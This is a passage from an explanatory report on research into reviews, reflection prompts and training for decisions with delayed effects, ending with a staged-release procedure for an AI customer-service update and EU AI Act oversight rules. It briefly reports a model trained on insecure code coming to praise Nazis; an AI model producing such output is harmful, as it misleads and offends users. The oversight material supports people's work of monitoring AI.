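If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had reviews did better than about 75 per cent of those who had none. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of about 25 per cent, which probably refers to the move from the 50th to the 75th percentile rather than to 25 per cent more work or 25 per cent fewer mistakes. Keiser and Arthur (2020), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)*, found a somewhat larger effect of 0.79 across 61 studies.

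Reviews helped individuals and teams about equally, in simulations and in real work. This is the best evidence for any of the procedures, but it probably overstates the benefit somewhat. Of the 31 studies behind Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's figure, 29 were published, and journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Some studies also relied on people's ratings of their own performance. The gains may not last either. Muñoz (2022) studied how skills fade after such reviews and suggests that trainers add other strategies for long-term retention.

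Both meta-analyses cover performance in general, so they can't show how well reviews help people notice delayed effects. A review held straight after an event will miss anything that has not happened yet. The MORO team would have learned little about its nutrition campaign on the day the specialists left. It needed to look a year later, when people's diets had changed.

### Questions in the middle of a task

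Supervisors can also question themselves while they work. In *Metacognitive Prompting Aids Dynamic Decision-Making*, Evans, Güss and Boot (2011) randomly divided 69 students into three groups, which all played a ten-minute fire-fighting simulation. Halfway through, one group had up to six minutes to write down what they understood well, what they did not, and what they would do differently. Another group solved anagrams for six minutes, because some psychologists believe complex decisions benefit from incubation, a period spent on something unrelated. The third group played without a break.

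| Group | Forest saved |
|---|---|
| Answered the three questions | 79% |
| Solved anagrams | 68% |
| Had no break | 61% |

The students who answered the questions did reliably better than those without a break. Their advantage over the anagram group was less certain (p = 0.085).

The questions apparently helped students notice a gap in their knowledge of the controls. Trucks and helicopters in this simulation do not spray water until the player switches on a command. Thirty seconds after the break, students who had answered the questions had switched it on for an average of 4.8 of their six units, compared with 3.6 among those who had played straight through. The students who answered the questions may have reread the instructions, remembered them or found the command by trial and error. The result is good evidence that stopping to think helps people learn an unfamiliar system, but it doesn't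 show that the students became better at anticipating how a fire would spread.

Donovan, Güss and Naslund (2015), in *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection*, tried similar questions with 69 graduate business students who ran the CHOCO FINE company in a simulation. One group first saw a ten-minute presentation on the steps of decision making and kept a handout that asked what they had done well, what they could do better and how they could make better use of the steps. This group's balance averaged $1.66 million over eight simulated months, compared with $1.22 million for the other students. The effect was large (d = 0.97), although both averages were below the starting balance of about $2.18 million.

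The two groups were separate sections of the same course, so the gap in results may partly reflect differences between the classes. Trained students also employed an average of 16 sales representatives, compared with 23 in the other group. Students with fewer representatives generally did better, so lower costs may explain some of the gain.

The trained students changed their decisions more often and dealt better with the unmet demand for nut chocolate. But when their balance had fallen below $2 million after two months, they were no more likely than the others to change course. If the questions had made them check their own decisions, their response to bad results should have improved most. The study can't show how often students used the questions.

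### A reader who did not make the decision

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* that people find it harder to notice bias in their own judgements than in those of others. The analysts and students they tested rated themselves as less biased than the average person. This is a reason to have someone else review the results of a decision, and a newcomer also has no earlier choices to defend.

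There is little direct evidence that bringing in a newcomer works in a control room. At Three Mile Island, one newcomer may have helped to end the leak, but an earlier one, who faced the same confusing instruments as the crew, had missed it. A newcomer therefore needs the original data as well as the team's account of it.

Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A colleague's opinion probably has a similar effect, so the reader should write down their own conclusion before hearing what the team thinks.

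Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents, to keep them attentive. But each rotation brings in someone who doesn't know the history, as happened at Chernobyl and Texas City, so rotation depends on a thorough handover. Overseers also need the authority to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

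### Training and where it failed to transfer

The Lohhausen study was an early test of training, in which the researchers varied the training that the mayors received. The effects were modest and attracted much less attention than the weak link between intelligence and success. Many later readers overlooked that the study was an experiment.

Courses in system dynamics teach people about stocks, flows and delays, often with simulations. Sterman's machinery game showed that knowing the theory is not enough. *Improving Decision Making and Learning in Dynamic Tasks* argues for adding systematic debriefing to such simulations so that people can correct their mental models.

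There is limited experimental support for practising on many different systems to prepare for surprises. Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, propose "crisis flight simulators" on the premise that decision makers improve only by living through scenarios. In an experiment, Kretzschmar and Süss trained 110 students for up to seven hours on five simulations and then tested them on a sixth. The trained students were better than a control group at finding out how the new system worked, but no better at controlling it.

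Hermida and Güss, in *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training*, suggest that this training may have failed to improve control because it included no feedback and no instruction about errors. They tried the opposite, talking participants through 16 common errors for ten minutes without any practice in avoiding them. The errors came from Dörner and Güss's list of 24. In WINFIRE, the median participant saved 97 per cent of the forest with training and 84 per cent without it. In CHOCO FINE, trained participants finished with an average of $1.27 million and untrained participants with $0.96 million, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

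The WINFIRE result is impressive for ten minutes of training, but it doesn't show that participants avoided the errors on the list. Trained players changed their commands more often in the first minute, and players who did so tended to save more forest. Trained players also scored higher on a measure the researchers designed to detect both doing too little and doing too much. Hermida and Güss interpret this as less hesitation. The warning may simply have made people act sooner, which helps when fighting a fire.

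Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave more than half of one European country's national risk analysts a 40-minute training session, which combined an explanation of biases with a group exercise based on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Afterwards, the analysts showed less confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They also improved on questions outside their field. But the study had no untrained comparison group and measured bias only with questionnaires. The researchers did not check whether the analysts' risk forecasts improved.

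The clearest gains came from repeated practice on one system, as in Fu and Gonzalez's 20 beer games. A team that supervises a particular system would probably do best to practise on a simulation of it, with a different delay or fault in each run and a review after it.

### A worked procedure for an AI update

Suppose a company uses an AI model to answer customers' questions and handle refunds, and its developers want to release an update that gives shorter answers. The table sets out a procedure they could follow. Steps marked "Tested" are supported by experiments in other settings, but the full sequence is untested.

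| Step | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the expected effect | Answers become a fifth shorter, and customers still get the help they need | Untested |
| 2. Record when it should appear | Length changes on the first day; unsolved problems show within a week | Untested |
| 3. Name three things that might worsen | More customers return with the same problem, more refunds are wrong, more people ask for a human | Tested, as part of a premortem |
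| 4. Set the condition for stopping or reversing | Restore the old version if over 9% of customers return within a week, or at once if a refund goes to the wrong person | Borrowed from industrial plants |
| 5. Release in stages | 1% of customers for 14 days, then 10%, then everyone | Borrowed from other software |
| 6. Review at the recorded time | Compare the results with steps 1 to 4 on day 14, and again at each later stage | Tested, as an after-action review |
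| 7. Have someone else read the result | A colleague from another team sees the figures before hearing the developers' opinion | Untested |

The stages have to last longer than the delay. Suppose the service handles 100,000 conversations a day, each with a different customer. If the company gives the update to 1 per cent of customers on the first day, 10 per cent on the second, 50 per cent on the third and everyone from the fourth, the new version will have handled 461,000 conversations by the end of day 7, before any of these customers has had a full week to return. If the company stays at 1 per cent all week, the new version will have handled 7,000.

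The size of the first stage matters as well. Suppose that 8 per cent of customers normally return within a week, and that a harmful update would raise this to 10 per cent. By the end of day 14, the 7,000 customers from the first week have all had their seven days. Chance typically moves their rate by

√(0.08 · 0.92 / 7,000)

or about 0.3 percentage points, so a limit of 9 per cent separates a harmless update from a harmful one in more than 99 cases out of 100. If the developers decided on day 8, using only the 1,000 customers from the first day, they would stop a harmless update about one time in eight and miss a harmful one about one time in seven. A wrongly addressed refund is different, because a single case is enough to show that something is seriously wrong.

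Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but people may still ignore it. The Chernobyl crew ran their test below the required control-rod margin. They could not read the margin continuously, and nobody had explained to them why it mattered. The developers should therefore display the return rate next to its limit, record the reason for the limit and name the person who will restore the old version.

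The three predicted problems will not cover every side effect. Training a model on insecure code led it to praise Nazis, which nobody would have listed as a likely result. The reader in step 7 should therefore also read a random sample of conversations, including some unrelated to answer length or refunds.

The same steps work on a smaller scale for an AI agent. Before an agent removes duplicate entries from a customer database, its supervisor can write down how many entries it should remove and which later job, such as sending the next morning's invoices, would reveal a mistake. The agent can work first on a copy, then on one region's entries, and then on the rest. The supervisor might stop it if it changes anything outside the database, or if an error remains ten steps after it appears. In Zhao and colleagues' successful runs, agents usually recovered within about five steps, so a ten-step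 limit would leave most of them time to correct themselves. Actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, need approval beforehand, because setting a condition for reversing them would be useless.

### Slower work, routine reviews and hesitation

Waiting has a cost if the update is good. Suppose a good update would spare 1 per cent of customers a second contact, while a bad one would cause an extra contact for 2 per cent. Under the fast schedule, the company would probably notice a bad update by the end of day 9, when the customers from the first two days have had their week. Staying at 1 per cent for 14 days would then prevent about 12,900 extra contacts if the update is bad, and forgo about 11,500 spared contacts if it is good. If p is the probability that the update is bad, the slow release is better when

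p · 12,900 > (1 − p) · 11,500

which means that p must be above about 47 per cent. Few companies would release an update with such poor odds, so the slow schedule isn't worth it if the worst outcome is a second conversation. But if each harmed customer loses ten times as much as each helped customer gains, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent. The full procedure therefore makes sense for changes that could do serious or lasting damage, and a minor change may need only a prediction and a way back.

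Reviews can also become routine. People who fill in the same form for every release may copy the three risks from the last one, just as people who approve an agent's actions all day stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction at strategic points, which suggests doing a few careful reviews instead of many quick ones.

Some people may use a review to block a plan. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that participants in a government premortem can weaken a strategy or prolong the process in a futile attempt to remove every risk. They also worry about leaks, so they have held premortems in a trusted group and without a written record. A company may have similar fears about a document that lists how its product could cause harm. But without a record, nobody can compare the predictions with the results, and someone new to the plan has no earlier review to start from.

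Hesitation is the most serious drawback when a situation is getting worse. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, the simulated fire was paused while the students answered their questions, but a real fire would keep burning. Hermida and Güss point out that it can be right to act quickly with little planning when a fire is approaching a town. Their list of errors includes both planning too little and planning too much, and people still have to judge which applies. Stopping conditions can help in an emergency if the team has agreed on them beforehand, because the person on duty can act without calling a meeting.

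### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including some used in recruitment and critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. They must also be able to intervene and to stay alert to automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name.

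These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 does not mention delayed effects. An overseer could meet its requirements by checking each output carefully, without recording an expected result or returning later to see what happened. Its reference to anomalies could include a fault that appears after several weeks, but only if someone is still looking for one. The Act comes closer to addressing delayed effects in a separate requirement that providers monitor high-risk systems after they reach the market. This monitoring resembles what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which often draws on combined data from days or weeks.
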